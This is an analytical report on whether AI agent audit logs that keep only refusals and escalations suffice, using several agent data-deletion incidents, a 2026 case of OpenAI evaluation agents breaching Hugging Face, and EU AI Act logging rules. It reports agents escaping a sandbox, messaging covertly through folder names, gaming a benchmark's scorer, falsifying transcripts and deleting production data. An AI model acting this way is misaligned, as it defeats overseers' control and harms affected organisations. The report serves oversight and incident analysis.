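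Nian and colleagues timed their tool-call gate, Aegis, to find out whether recording every call slows an agent down. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Aegis would therefore add about 3.3 seconds to a run of 400 calls, while a single response from a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

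That delay includes checking each call against the rules, which a system with an exception-only log has to do anyway. Discarding the entries for permitted calls would save storage but probably very little time.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a run of 400 harmless calls would produce about five exceptions, so an exception-only log could consist largely of false alarms.

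The researchers also tested what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the right keys can later work out which agent wrote which part of a shared text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, the method scored 21.5% to 24.5% on attribution by agent, while the alternatives scored at most 4.2%.

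Those last figures are hard to interpret. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time on a simple authorship test, but the alternatives scored much lower, which suggests that the researchers used a stricter measure. The method identifies who wrote a text, not who ran a command, and someone has to set it up before anything goes wrong. It would not have helped Railway or PocketOS find out who had sent the deletion request.

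Nian and colleagues' third piece of evidence is a scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings. They treat weak security as a sign of weak auditability, which is reasonable but indirect. The raw count may also be inflated. When they ran a later version of the same scanner on another agent, OpenClaw, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

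The researchers got all these results with their own tools. They have not audited a working system from start to finish, and they do not say what level of coverage is good enough. The paper's definitions are more useful than its results for judging an exception-only log, because anyone can apply the definitions to a particular chain of events.

### An invented run of 400 actions

Suppose a booking company asks a coding agent to remove an unused test database. Over an afternoon the agent takes 400 actions, all of them relevant to an audit. The gate permits 392, blocks six and escalates two. Fourteen of the 400 form a chain that ends with the agent deleting the production database by mistake. The gate escalates only the deletion from this chain, and a supervisor approves it. This example favours the exception-only log, because the one entry it keeps from the chain is the most important.

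| Step | What the agent does | Phase | Gate's decision | In an exception-only log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Reads the request, a settings file and an old migration note | Reading | Allow | No |
| 4 | Copies a database ID from the old note, which gives the production database's ID by mistake | Reading | Allow | No |
| 5–8 | Runs four checks for recent users, but on the test server, and finds none | Checking | Allow | No |
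| 9 | Turns off deletion protection for that ID | Preparing | Allow | No |
| 10–12 | Deletes three backups stored under that ID | Preparing | Allow | No |
| 13 | Writes a summary describing the database as unused | Preparing | Allow | No |
| 14 | Deletes the database after a supervisor approves | Approval and deletion | Escalate | Yes |

The other escalation was a request to install a program, and the six blocked actions were attempts to open websites the company didn't allow. Suppose also that all eight entries are complete.

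| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage of the whole run | 8 of 400 actions | 2% |
| Action coverage of the chain | 1 of 14 actions | About 7% |
| Record fidelity | All needed details in all eight entries | 100% |
| Lifecycle coverage of the chain | 1 of 4 phases | 25% |
| Gap burden of the chain | Steps 1 to 13 | 13 steps |

The 7% coverage figure somewhat understates the log's value, because it counts every action equally and the deletion matters much more than reading the request. The one entry records which database the agent deleted, when, who approved it and what the supervisor saw on screen. That is enough if the only question is whether anyone authorised the deletion.

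It doesn't explain how the mistake happened. From the log alone, an investigator could not determine:

- where the agent got the wrong ID
- whether it checked for users, and on which server
- whether it turned off deletion protection, or whether the protection had been off for months
- whether it deleted the backups, or whether someone else had
- whether the summary that the supervisor read matched what the agent had found
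- whether it had made a fresh backup first, if the company's rules required one

As with the leaked client data, a missing entry could mean that the agent never took a step, or that it took the step and the gate allowed it. The difference affects what the company should fix. Here the agent checked for users four times before the deletion, and the company needs to correct the server address. An investigator who finds no entry for the checks might conclude that the agent skipped them, and add an instruction to check for users before deleting anything, which would leave the address wrong.

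A missing entry is stronger evidence when the gate never simply allows the action in question. If the rules send every database deletion to a supervisor, and the log contains only one such referral, the agent probably deleted only one database through that gate. This inference requires configuration records showing that the rule was in force and the gate was running all afternoon, and most of those are themselves records of permitted changes.

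Numbering all 400 actions, including those whose entries the system discards, would be an easy improvement. If the deletion is action 371 and the previous entry in the log is action 206, the investigator would know that the agent took 164 actions in between rather than sitting idle, but not what those actions were.

### The best case for keeping only exceptions

A defender of exception-only logs could accept all of this and argue that a company should require approval for every action that could do serious harm. The log would then always record the decisive step, its exact target, the person who approved it and the information that person had. Backups and the affected system's own logs could supply much of the remaining evidence.

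PocketOS is a good example for this argument because a single request did all the damage. If that request had needed Crane's approval, the log would have contained the volume's ID and the token, and Crane would very likely have refused. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a deleted production database as one of their test scenarios for *Agent Flight Recorder*. They ask which tool call ran, which guardrail evaluated it and whether a person approved, all of which a complete escalation entry records.

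Approval gates can also prevent the harm, which a log of routine reads can't do by itself. A small company that had to choose would probably do better to require approval for deletions than to log every file its agent opened. Nian and colleagues themselves list selective recording as a way to reduce cost and protect privacy, although they insist that an allowed action still needs a trace.

A gate could preserve more of the chain by saving recent history whenever it escalates something, just as Regulation 157's recorder for automated cars keeps a lane change if an emergency follows soon after. In the invented example, a temporary buffer covering the whole afternoon would have preserved all 14 steps, and the company could still discard the history of uneventful runs. This is probably the most attractive version of the idea, but it is not strictly an exception-only log, because it also keeps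 permitted operations. It still works only if some step in the chain triggers the gate.

### When small permitted steps cause the harm

An approval gate is less helpful when something the agent did earlier makes the approved step look harmless. This happened on 26 February 2026 to DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in the newsletter alexeyondata. Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a "state file" that lists the infrastructure it manages.

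1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without the state file. Terraform therefore behaved as if nothing existed and began creating duplicates.
2. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates.
3. He copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and told the agent to use it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system.
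5. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev let it.

The command destroyed the course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* attributes the loss to a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions.

Replacing one file at step 4 caused the clean-up to delete the production database, and few gates would escalate such a replacement. A gate at step 5 would have recorded the destructive command, but Grigorev would probably have approved it because he thought at the time that it looked logical. The log would then have shown that the owner authorised a clean-up, with nothing to explain why it removed the database. A provenance graph could have linked the old folder to the deletion only if the log had kept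 the permitted file operations.

A more informative approval request might have prevented the loss. Terraform can produce a plan of its changes before making them, and a gate could have required Grigorev to read the list of what Terraform was about to destroy. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. This supports using gates, provided the request describes the action's effects as well as its name.

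In another case, the user approved one deletion but lost files through a different action. The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* quotes a post by Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. The agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder of photographs from the past 15 years while trying to rename something. An exception-only log would have recorded the approved deletion but not the renaming, so a reader might easily have blamed the wrong action.

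Sometimes no single step may be decisive. Suppose a rule requires approval for deleting more than 1,000 records at once, and an agent deletes 900 at a time. After 200 calls, it would have deleted 180,000 records without triggering an exception. A preset limit on the daily total would catch this.

### Harm that nobody wrote a rule for

Rules often check the text of a command, which can differ from what the command does. In the Cursor forum report *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user describes asking the agent to move a folder to another drive. The agent moved it and then decided to delete the empty original. A mistake in the quotation marks changed the target from that folder to the whole C: drive, and the user lost about 200 gigabytes. A rule against deleting an entire drive might have missed the command, because its text may have appeared to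 target only the empty folder.

Even a detailed log entry could be misleading here. *Agent Flight Recorder* stores the action the model proposed separately from the command the system sent. But the program that receives the command can change the command's meaning when it interprets the quotation marks. To find out what the command deleted, an investigator would need a record of its effects or the operating system's log of deleted files.

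The rule in the PocketOS case was too narrow in another way. In its explanation to Crane, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive "git" commands unless asked. Git tracks versions of code, and the deletion request to Railway did not involve it. The agent interpreted the instruction broadly and admitted breaking it, but software enforcing its literal wording would have found no violation.

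In July 2026, the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, lost about 15% of its archive. The details come second-hand from The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, which explains that Claude Code wrote a command to clear a cache, using a placeholder for the folder's name. The safety checks allowed the command, but the computer replaced the placeholder with nothing, so it began deleting the whole file system. When the agent noticed and tried to stop the deletion, a safety classifier blocked its attempts twice. An exception-only log could mislead in this case, because it would record the two blocks but not the command that caused the deletion.

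If that account is right, an exception-only log would have recorded two blocked actions, both attempts to limit the damage. It would have been more misleading than an empty log, because someone who read only those entries could conclude that the safety system had protected a legitimate job from interference.

### Relying on backups and other people's logs

The defence of exception-only logs also assumes that other records will survive. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all got their data back, which is some evidence for this assumption. In Grigorev's case, Amazon's console listed an event for the previous night's backup, but he couldn't open the backup. Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. They could also see the request to delete everything. Grigorev could benefit from the records of the event and the request because Amazon logged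 permitted operations, which an exception-only log would have left out.

Those outside records may belong to the victim if an agent harms another organisation, as OpenAI's evaluation agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. They may also disappear with the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that, while rebuilding a test environment, followed links from the test folders into live ones and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. The incident also damaged the project's Git repository, so the history of how the files had changed could not be recovered.

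Restoring a backup can destroy evidence. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards the AI conversation context along with changes to the database. A customer who restored the data before saving the conversation could lose part of the best record of how the agent came to delete the data.

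## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

In the deletion cases, the people who lost data knew whose agent had deleted it because they had started the agent themselves. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company couldn't tell whose they were. OpenAI was running them, but this wasn't discovered until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Both companies have since published reconstructions, and outside researchers have examined much of OpenAI's evidence, so the incident is unusually well documented.

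### From a sandbox to another company's servers

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a repository that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

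Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they shared one repository and discovered that they could leave messages in it by creating folders with the messages as their names. In the first message on what became the main message board, an agent asked for ideas about a task it had judged impossible.

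The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

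The intrusion developed over six days:

- On 8 July, agents got past OpenAI's controls and reached the internet.
- On 9 July, they took over a computing environment that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud provider, and began using it as a base.
- On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them to the board.
- On 11 July, agents uploaded specially made datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose secrets and later to run the agents' commands.
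- On 12 and 13 July, they spread through Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private code.

OpenAI found that the agents ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later.

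### Hugging Face: logs from the intruders' base

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 events. A fuller timeline, published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July.

Hugging Face got most of this evidence from outside its own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that, while expelling the intruders, it retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the environment they had taken over at Modal. It then matched the actions in those logs with records from its own servers. If the agents had deleted their logs, or if Hugging Face had only blocked the connection, it would have had only its platform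 records.

The 17,600 actions are only those Hugging Face could recover, so the true total may be higher. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* rise from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, a Saturday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The logs were hard to analyze because the agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and the commercial AI models that Hugging Face first tried refused to process real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and used it to decipher most of the material. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

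### OpenAI: repository logs, proxy logs and transcripts

On OpenAI's side, repository logs showed agents creating folders and requesting outside addresses. Logs from an internal web proxy showed that agents in an unrelated training run had written to Hugging Face as early as May. OpenAI also had security alerts and transcripts of the agents' runs, including their reasoning.

OpenAI connected these records to the Hugging Face intrusion only after its staff compared notes with Hugging Face. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials revoked, they learned that it had already revoked them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI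 accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's repository and the same outside storage account in its investigation.

The two companies' records could be matched because each had logged operations that its systems accepted, and the same credentials appeared in both logs. If either company had logged only refused operations, its log would have been much less likely to contain the credentials, because they worked.

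### METR and Redwood: 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts and about 1.2 million entries copied from the part of the repository that served as the main message board. Those entries contained more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. Most entries were fragments, because the agents split each file across many folder names.

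The researchers identified 5,855 files split across 1,048,169 entries, an average of 179 pieces per file, and could decode 4,489 of the files. If OpenAI had kept only a random sample of 99% of the entries, a file in 179 pieces would have had about a 17% chance of surviving whole.

The transcripts METR and Redwood used had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The researchers estimated the missing times from the points before and after where an agent had happened to see the current time. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the test favoured stretches with many known times, and one estimate was about nine hours out. If two agents acted a minute apart, the estimates could therefore put their actions in the wrong order.

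To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, they also tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to their authors. They found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and a probable source for six more, and concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps where a sandbox had reset. A small share of the agents' communication also took place elsewhere, including on outside services.

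Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, mostly in small tests, although OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Agents could also have altered the message board, because they had gained administrator access to the repository before OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. The researchers found no agent that had succeeded in deleting a message.

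People read very little of this material, which is probably the most serious limit. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, a person reading 15,000 words an hour would need about 65 working years to read them all. The full set would take up about 10 gigabytes and cost around 26 cents a month to store, at the price assumed earlier for Elastic's tool-call records. METR estimates that the AI analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

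The analysts were agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. One analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analyst didn't make clear that an agent's misleading description of a change to Hugging Face's code was deceptive. The researchers couldn't rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled them, and they expect that some errors remain.

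OpenAI also set the scope of the review, from 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The researchers say no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

This evidence left some questions open. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers suspect that an outside process shut them down, but don't know which one. Ending a run is normally a permitted operation, but a record of who or what ended each one might have answered the question.

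### Searching for signs of intrusion

OpenAI at first gave the researchers only about 285 transcripts. It had picked these by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or the weaknesses the agents had exploited. To test how complete this set was, OpenAI took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and looked for the agents that wrote them. Only a quarter of the messages came from agents in the set, though the true share was probably a little higher.

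For the researchers' last visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July whose transcript mentioned the main message board, whether or not the agent had done anything suspicious. This found 1,196 transcripts. Combined with the earlier ones, they covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

The first search missed most of the attack even though OpenAI already knew roughly what had happened and which methods the agents had used. With an exception-only log, suspicious events have to be identified as they happen, when far less is known. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was choosing whole transcripts and assembled the first set quickly. But OpenAI could correct its mistake because it still had the other transcripts. If it had kept only the first 285, the researchers would have had a much poorer picture of how the agents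 worked together and might not have been able to tell how much was missing.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, which was a reasonable inference from the datasets they took. The agents' reasoning suggests a somewhat different motive. METR and Redwood had an AI analyst classify 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. About 60% mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked or to get its source code. About 30% were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. The researchers did not check these classifications closely, and the two aims often overlapped.

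Many agents didn't need the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the string of data that they were supposed to capture as proof of success. METR's understanding is that they could have got a perfect score by submitting this string. OpenAI had no transcript check in place, but the agents thought that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended method.

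The evidence for that mistaken belief is in the reasoning text and the messages, and even a complete log of actions would not have revealed it. Reasoning text isn't always reliable, but here hundreds of agents wrote similar things before they acted, which makes it better evidence than an explanation an agent gives afterwards.

### Three alerts and three conclusions

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI's report then describes three alerts that each led to a different conclusion.

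On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many network addresses for services it can connect to. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the repository to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. This diagnosis was largely correct and came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

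The second alert came on 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents made the repository unavailable. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the repository offline, preserved its storage, replaced it with a rebuilt version and blocked the weakness the agents had used. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

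The agents first gained administrator access on 26 June, nine days before this alert. They might have gone unnoticed for longer if they had put less load on the system.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time of the second alert. The responders to the first alert had already identified the board. A record of escalations could have connected the two incidents, which OpenAI treated separately, if it had included the responders' findings and someone had read it on 5 July.

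The third alert, which led OpenAI to the intrusion, came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first breached Hugging Face. It concerned unusual requests by accounts associated with the repository. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and started stopping the runs five and a half hours later. They had no reason at first to connect the alert with Hugging Face, because the agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. Credentials in the agents' stored files revealed the connection the next day.

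### Sorting the 69 key events

OpenAI's report ends with a table of 69 key technical events between 20 April and 20 July. Each row below is classified by its main event. "Successful" means an agent's action went ahead, whether or not it had the intended result.

| Period | Blocked | Escalated | Successful | Responders' own steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April to 5 July | 0 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 6 July | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
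| 8 to 13 July | 0 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| 19 to 20 July | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 63 | 3 |

The blocked row covers three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt repository. The escalated rows are the alerts of 5 and 19 July. Two of the successful rows also include a failed attempt. A third successful row describes a clean-up without specifying who did it. It counts here as the agents' work because responders only began stopping the runs 26 minutes later.

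These counts don't measure how often OpenAI's controls stopped the agents. OpenAI compiled the table in hindsight to explain how the intrusion happened, so it favours steps that worked. Sixteen rows begin with "First", and the table mostly leaves out the failures before each first success. It omits the alert of 27 June and a refusal on 9 July, when OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet and the agent then found a way around them through the repository. The full record may contain many more refusals.

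### What an exception-only log would have kept

Excluding the responders' steps, an exception-only version of the table would contain three of 66 rows, an action coverage of about 5%. It would have no entries for nearly 13 days, from the early afternoon of 6 July to midday on 19 July, and the whole intrusion into Hugging Face falls within that gap.

The last entry before the gap could easily mislead a reader into thinking that OpenAI's repair had worked. It would show that three attempts to reach the outside world failed just after OpenAI rebuilt the repository, but agents reached the internet about 35 hours later. The invented agent that tried to export a client's file left the same kind of record, which included the refusal but not the email that followed.

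A real exception-only log would have been more informative than three rows. With the responders' notes attached, it would have shown that evaluation agents had been misusing the repository since June and had taken control of it at least once. It would also have recorded the refusal of 9 July. OpenAI told METR that its sandboxes' direct access to Hugging Face was blocked at times. If the network controls logged those blocked attempts with their destinations, the log would also have given investigators the victim's name.

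But the log would not have shown that agents got in by another route, what they took, or how hundreds of them had divided up the work. Most of that evidence is in the messages. METR explains that an agent could post on the main board with only the minimal permission needed to install packages. One agent could send stolen credentials to another without any access rule failing, because the repository treated each message as a successful request to create a folder.

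OpenAI could hardly have detected these requests by looking for unusual activity in the repository, because most of the activity there seems to have been misuse. The copied part of the repository held about 20 million entries. Working with an OpenAI employee, the researchers sampled the entries that weren't messages. They estimate that more than 90% came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks and that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use.

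The agents' messages were in the names of the folders they created, so a log that recorded each request without the folder name would have had an entry for every message but none of the text. LogApprox, which thins logs by replacing similar file names with a general pattern, could also have removed some of the text.

Hugging Face would also have struggled to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of exceptions alone. Such a log would have kept the alarm that the company's detection system raised by connecting several security signals. It would also have kept some refusals, such as a scanner rejecting files in which agents had left a secret token, and servers denying the agents access after the company revoked their credentials. The servers' refusals, like those in the Microsoft mail intrusion, came after the intruders had taken the data.

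Hugging Face needed records of successful access to say that agents had reached only five customer datasets. Those records had to show which datasets the agents had opened and give reason to believe that they had opened no others.

### A warning a day earlier

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under the new rules, staff who receive such a page must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the monitoring and the pause rule had both been in place and worked as intended, they would probably have prevented the intrusion.

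In a separate test, OpenAI ran an automatic reviewer that its coding product already uses on some of the runs from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Because an exception-only log records only what checks flag, adding this reviewer would have captured far more of the attack. The log would probably still have lacked many of the harmless-looking steps and messages in between.

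Both claims come from OpenAI, and both rely on hindsight. The company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence that the system would detect the next one. OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the system raises. Detection alone also isn't enough, because responders to the 27 June alert understood much of what the agents were doing and still let the evaluation continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than a better detector would.

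Still, the claim is plausible, and it is the best argument in this case for putting effort into escalation. Promptly paging someone could have prevented harm, even though the page could not have explained that harm. The complete log did not stop the agents between 8 and 13 July, when nobody was reading it.

Even if OpenAI staff had been paged early, they would still have had to investigate permitted actions. The agents took over the Modal customer's environment on 9 July, nearly two days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. If the page had come after that takeover, staff could have stopped every run but would still have had to identify the Modal customer as a victim. The break-in went through systems outside OpenAI's control, so the evidence would have been in the transcripts, the message board and the repository's record of accepted requests.

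## The EU AI Act and official guidance: what must be logged

The EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs, but it would probably not have required the logs used to explain the Hugging Face intrusion. The requirement covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, mostly based on their use, and OpenAI's agents were working on test problems in computer security. The requirement also doesn't apply until December 2027. Official guidance on AI agents recommends much fuller records, but it is voluntary.

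### Article 12: three purposes and no general list

Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk, or to a substantial modification of it
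- helping the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to monitor it once it is on the market
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

The Act doesn't specify which events these are. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide, advises companies to identify them from their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. NIST leaves US agencies a similar choice, but under the Act the provider makes much of that choice before a customer uses the system.

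Only remote biometric identification has a minimum list. This covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Their logs must include:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

Suppose police use such a system at a station for a day. It checks 50,000 faces and finds 12 matches. Someone stopped by mistake could learn from the log which image and watchlist produced the match, and who confirmed it. But the log need not include the other 49,988 faces, or even their number, so an investigator could not tell whether the system had missed a wanted person.

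Lawmakers therefore accepted a log that keeps only the images that led to a match. Keeping a picture of everyone who walked through the station would have been a serious intrusion on privacy. The log must still record every period of use, including those without a match.

### Keeping logs and reporting incidents

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. If someone loses a job opportunity in January because of a system's mistake and discovers it in September, a company that kept its logs for only six months may no longer have them.

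Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

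The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Article 73 doesn't specify what the log should contain, but a provider with no record of permitted actions could struggle to establish a cause within 15 days.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 19 and 26. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) says the rules were postponed because the technical standards were not ready and some countries were late in appointing the bodies that would enforce the rules. Article 73 is in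 a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so it will probably have little effect before the new dates.

### Which agents the rules cover

Annex III lists uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, essential public services, critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but not if it were used only to summarise sales meetings. A system that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date, can be exempt if it doesn't profile people.

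The July amendment clarified that AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or automation is not a safety component of a product unless its failure could endanger health or safety. The rules would therefore probably not cover an agent that books maintenance visits for a lift company, but they would cover one that controls the lift's brakes.

Most of the systems that caused harm in the earlier cases would also fall outside Article 12. Writing software and managing databases are not listed uses, so the article would not ordinarily have covered the agents that deleted data at Replit and PocketOS. It would not have covered Knight Capital's trading router either. Automated cars come under vehicle law, which has its own rules on recorders. The Act has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including reporting serious incidents, but these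 duties include no equivalent of Article 12's logging requirement.

### Could an exception-only log comply?

The wording of Article 12 gives some support to a company that wants to log only exceptions, such as refusals and referrals to a person. It requires logging of relevant events rather than all events, and a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". Refusals and referrals are plainly relevant to risk. Lawmakers also wrote a minimum list of what biometric systems must log, but did not write one for other systems.

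But Article 12 requires traceability of the system's "functioning", most of which is routine. The first purpose also covers situations that *may* lead to a risk, which can arise before any rule has blocked anything. Monitoring is even harder from exceptions alone, because many faults show up only as a pattern in ordinary decisions.

Suppose a recruitment agent handles 10,000 applications and refers borderline ones to a recruiter.

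| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rejected by the agent alone | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| Passed to the next stage by the agent alone | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| Referred to a recruiter | 100 | 100 |

An exception-only log would contain the 200 referrals, split evenly between men and women, but omit the decisions that show the agent rejecting 70% of women and 50% of men. Without those decisions, nobody would know to check for discrimination. The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, since the applicants' qualifications may have differed.

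An exception-only log would therefore probably fail for most high-risk agents, but a log that recorded every decision without much of the detail might well pass. There is no ruling yet because the duty does not apply yet.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. If the recruiter approved 100 rejections at three seconds each, a log of only the approvals would make it look as though a person had checked them. An investigator could detect the rushed review only if the log also recorded how long each application was open and what the recruiter saw.

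### Two draft standards

Technical standards will specify much of what Article 12 leaves open. If the Commission accepts a European standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then start by assuming that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

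Two standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is international, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and ties it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, described a faster procedure for AI standards. A draft that does well in the comment stage can skip the final vote, and any comments are left for the next version. The first published logging standard could therefore contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

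An earlier version of the international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), requires companies to select events by risk, and to explain and justify their criteria in the system's technical documentation. Its triggers for logging include user requests and their outcomes, errors, suspected attacks and human intervention. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, describes one of the draft's three groups of triggers as routine system activity, so a log that records only exceptions would fit the draft badly.

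The international draft's introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a good argument for logging broadly at first and cutting back later, although the draft also warns that logging adds cost and can slow a system down.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, dated May 2026, is even less favourable to exception-only logs. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working as approved and within its intended purpose, which a list of refusals can't show.

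The European draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. If an agent should back up a database before deleting it and doesn't, the log could include an entry for the missing backup. Investigators then wouldn't have to guess what a gap in the log means, but only if someone had set up the software to check for the expected change.

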